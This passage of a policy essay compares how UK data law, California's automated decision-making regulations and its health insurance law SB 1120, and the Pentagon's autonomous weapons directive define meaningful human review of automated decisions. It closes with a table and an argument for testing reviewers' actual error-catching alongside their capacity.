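Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording makes the capacity test more explicit than the EU's "solely" does. An organisation must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

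The Act also changed the rules for solely automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Otherwise, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention.

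This gives organisations less reason to add a token human, because admitting that a process is automatic no longer exposes them to a near-ban. They still have some reason to, since the safeguards cost money.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, including the page *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). According to Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026), the ICO expects reviewers to examine a decision and the inputs and outputs behind it, and to have the authority and ability to change the result. A legal commentary published on Chambers adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

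Because of that timing, reviewing a decision after a complaint is different from taking part in making it, though organisations often treat the two as one job. If an applicant complains and a caseworker reopens her file, the office has provided one of the safeguards for an automated decision, but it has not shown that a person was meaningfully involved in the original refusal. The duty supervisor's position is less clear. He could stop any letter before it went out, but if he never opened one, it would be hard to argue that he was involved in the refusal.

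Organisations still lack a final version of the guidance. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's products on automated decisions as "forthcoming". An impact assessment published with the draft (ICO, 2026) found evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO has also written to 16 organisations that were probably using automated decisions in recruitment, and Guildwise HQ reports that they committed to act on the ICO's recommendations. Those commitments may have improved their hiring, but they are much weaker than the Uber fine and don't establish the minimum review required.

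Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go further. Its September 2026 report, which Crick quotes, states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also objects that powerful technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to find the risks.

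This matters for the back-wages error because the provider knows how its software classifies income and can fix it for every customer, while the office may see only a plausible figure. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence for developers. The committee also called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and approval of high-risk systems before use. A regulator that could refuse a system would add release approval to law that mostly deals with individual decisions. The proposals are not law, and the government had until mid-November to respond.

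### Two rules in California

California has one rule that lets businesses decide whether to involve a person, and another that does not. The first is a set of regulations on automated decision-making technology from the state's privacy agency, which applies to businesses' significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. It would not cover the benefits office, which is a public body.

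The regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business can stay outside them if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

If a landlord's software ranks prospective tenants and an employee accepts the ranking without further review, the landlord would have to comply with the regulations, which require notice beforehand and information about how the system works. People can generally opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. If the employee instead reads each application, understands what the ranking leaves out and can choose someone else, the regulations don't apply to the decision. They set out in detail what the employee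 must be able to do, but the landlord doesn't have to show that the employee improves the choices. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so no one has had a chance to enforce these duties.

The second rule, a law called SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. Software may help with their reviews, but it can't deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can make that decision. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

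An insurer can't avoid this duty by telling patients that a machine will decide or by offering them an appeal. But the law doesn't require a professional to approve every favourable decision. This is a sensible use of professionals' limited time if wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals. The arrangement resembles a benefits office that pays clear claims automatically but sends every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

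The requirement to consider a patient's history also makes it harder to comply with the law by simply signing off on a decision. A doctor who saw only a diagnosis code and a list of accepted treatments would struggle to comply when a refusal depended on medical necessity. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate, so an insurer could give a competent doctor the full record and only four minutes to decide. State regulators can inspect the software, but it is unclear whether they have penalised any insurer under the law, so its practical effect is uncertain.

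### Judgement over a weapon, without approval of each strike

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, still requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for international talks, the US government explained that such judgement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not involve manual control of it.

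Suppose a commander launches a weapon to search a stretch of sea for enemy missile boats for an hour. She chooses the area, time limit and type of target, and she has learned how the weapon distinguishes missile boats from fishing vessels. The weapon then selects and attacks a boat without further approval. Her decision to launch it could satisfy the directive, but not a rule requiring a person to approve each target. Under that stricter rule, the weapon could attack only after an operator had examined the boat and authorised the attack.

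The commander's judgement covers a set of possible attacks, so it depends heavily on how well she can predict them. If the only vessels in the area are warships, a few limits may be enough. If fishing boats regularly cross it, she may not know whether the weapon will identify the next one correctly. An operator who sees a clear image could catch a misidentification, but one with a blurred image and three seconds to respond might add little.

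The directive partly makes up for the lack of individual approval by requiring realistic testing before the weapon enters service and training operators in what it can and can't do. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before development and again before the military fields the weapon. Some types are exempt from this review, including certain systems that defend bases or ships under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

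These requirements test capacity and the weapon's expected performance, but the Pentagon itself applies them. A foreign civilian can't ask an arbitrator to decide whether the level of human judgement was appropriate, whereas Politico's journalists could take their dispute with their employer to arbitration. Military lawyers and the laws of war still limit what commanders may do, but the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

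Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, but the talks have not yet produced a treaty or an enforceable standard of human control. A group of government experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement, but countries disagree about whether it should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

### Whether the signing officer would pass

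Most of these rules test whether somebody could have made a difference, without measuring whether she did.

| Rule | Main test | Enforcement by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politico's union contract | Human oversight, plus results under its editorial standards | An arbitrator found breaches, and Politico agreed to end both tools |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Presence in the text, capacity in the guidelines and the Amsterdam case | Court rulings and the Uber fine, which is under appeal |
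| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Capacity, with effective oversight as the aim | None for high-risk systems, because the duties don't yet apply |
| UK data law | Capacity | The ICO has obtained commitments from 16 organisations |
| California's privacy regulations | Capacity | None, because existing users have until January 2027 |
| California's insurance law | Capacity, plus a professional qualification | In force, with an unclear record |
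| Pentagon directive | Capacity, plus the weapon's performance in tests | Internal review, with waivers available |

An organisation can comply with the law and still have a reviewer who misses most of the errors. If the benefits office gave its signing officer good training, the full file and enough time, and never penalised her for rejecting a letter, she would probably satisfy any capacity test that applied to her work, even if she caught only 400 of the 1,000 faulty letters. Many of the doctors who followed wrong AI advice in experiments also had the relevant evidence and were free to disagree.

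Lawmakers have some good reasons to test reviewers' capacity rather than their results. An inspector can check a reviewer's training, workload and powers before anyone is harmed, whereas a results test needs a reliable count of errors. A fixed pass mark could also be unfair to a reviewer with unusually difficult cases. And Article 22 protects more than accuracy, since it gives people a chance to explain themselves to someone who can change the decision.

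But evidence of capacity and evidence of results can support each other. If the officer catches only five of 100 planted errors, a regulator has reason to ask whether she has the time or information the office says she has. A rule could require any organisation that relies on a reviewer to run such a test and give the regulator the results, without setting one pass mark for every kind of work.

A contract can be more specific, because the parties know what the system does and which errors matter. The city could refuse to pay for the housing system until a benefits lawyer had tested it on irregular wages. The contract could require the provider to repair a confirmed fault within seven working days and let the office switch off automatic refusals in the meantime. It could also let a tenants' organisation take a breach to arbitration, since applicants are harmed if neither the city nor the provider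 enforces the contract.
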